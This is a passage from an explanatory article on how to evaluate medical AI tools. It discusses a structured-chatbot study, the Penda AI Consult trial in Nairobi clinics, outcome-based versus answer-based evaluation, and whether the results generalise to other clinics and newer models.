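Neither difference was statistically significant. With 13 people in one group, a single different answer would change that group's percentage by almost eight points. The study therefore shows that structure improves how people feel after the conversation, but not whether it improves the visit.

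Randomisation also protected less than usual against differences between the groups, because most of the 5,960 people randomised never started a conversation, and the researchers then excluded many conversations that had nothing to do with health or began elsewhere in the app. The remaining groups differed somewhat. For example, specialist appointments made up 35% of conversations with the structured chatbot and 23% of the others. Because both groups used a chatbot, the study cannot show whether either version is better than writing a list of questions on paper.

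### How embedding changes the evaluation

Testing a chatbot on written cases shows whether its answers are right. That is not enough once a clinic uses the guidance in its work, because an answer can be right without having any effect, or wrong without doing harm.

| | Chatbot tested alone | Guidance inside a clinic |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers evaluate | The answer | The software, the clinician and the clinic together |
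| What they measure | Whether the answer is correct | Action taken, time to care and the patient's outcome |
| What they compare it with | An answer agreed by experts | Usual care |

Suppose Marta visits a clinic on Tuesday evening and an alert tells the officer to test her for ketones. The alert helps only if the officer reads it, the clinic has test strips, and someone can get her to a hospital that night. If any of these is missing, she may still end up in intensive care even though the advice was correct. A researcher who follows Marta would record that as a failure, even if the alert itself would be scored as a success. A trial that follows patients therefore also tests the clinical context, such as the clinic's protocol and the care it can provide.

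When a trial measures the whole arrangement, a disappointing result is harder to explain. If patients do no better, the advice may have been poor, the officers may have ignored it, or most patients might have recovered anyway. Researchers therefore also need to record each step between the alert and the outcome. Penda recorded much of this, including every alert and whether the final check was still red. The trial measured how long consultations lasted, with a median of 11 minutes in both groups, but did not report how quickly patients who needed urgent care received it. For an illness like Marta's, measuring that delay could show a benefit long before a trial had enough deaths to compare.

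An imperfect system can compare favourably with usual care. Advice that is unsafe 4% of the time is a concern, but physicians found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without AI Consult. The two figures measure different things, so one cannot simply be subtracted from the other. Patient outcomes with and without the software are the comparison that matters, including any new harm it causes.

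Usual care also differs from place to place and changes over time. Penda already audited its officers' work regularly, which probably left less room for improvement. Its officers had used the older version of AI Consult in 47% of consultations in mid-2024. Half of them had access to the newer version during a rollout that ended four days before the trial began, and those officers gradually triggered fewer red alerts in the first place, which suggests they were learning from it. Some officers in the trial's comparison group had probably learned from AI Consult too, which would make its effect look smaller than in a clinic that had never used it.

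### Applying the results to other clinics and models

The more closely a system is tailored to one clinic, the less useful its results are for predicting how it would perform in another. Agweyu and colleagues tested GPT-4o with instructions written for Penda, inside Penda's record system, in private urban clinics with their own laboratories and pharmacies. A rural clinic with the same software but no laboratory would have to send patients elsewhere for many of the suggested tests, and some patients would not go.

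Small local details can make good advice wrong. The older version of AI Consult sometimes flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although this is normal at Nairobi's altitude. The newer version at first raised alerts when a child's record had no blood pressure reading, although Penda does not routinely measure blood pressure in children. Penda's staff found many such problems by watching officers at work and corrected them, but another clinic would have to look for its own problems.

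Richard Riley, one of the trial's statisticians, says researchers still need to test whether the findings apply in richer countries, where the standard of care is already high. Those countries may have fewer errors to prevent, so the same number of alerts could bring less benefit and more irritation.

New models come out faster than anyone can run a trial. Agweyu and colleagues published their results almost a year after the last patient enrolled, and by then newer models had overtaken GPT-4o. They describe their findings as a benchmark for one moment, not a fixed estimate of what AI can do. A better model might catch more errors, but it might also raise more alerts, and officers might learn to dismiss them.

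A clinic could test each new model without repeating a trial of nearly 10,000 patients. It could first run the new model silently beside the old one and have clinicians review the visits where the two disagree. It could then give the new model to a random half of its staff and compare the two groups on how often staff act on alerts and how soon patients receive urgent care. These comparisons need far fewer patients than a comparison of deaths, but they can't establish that fewer patients die.
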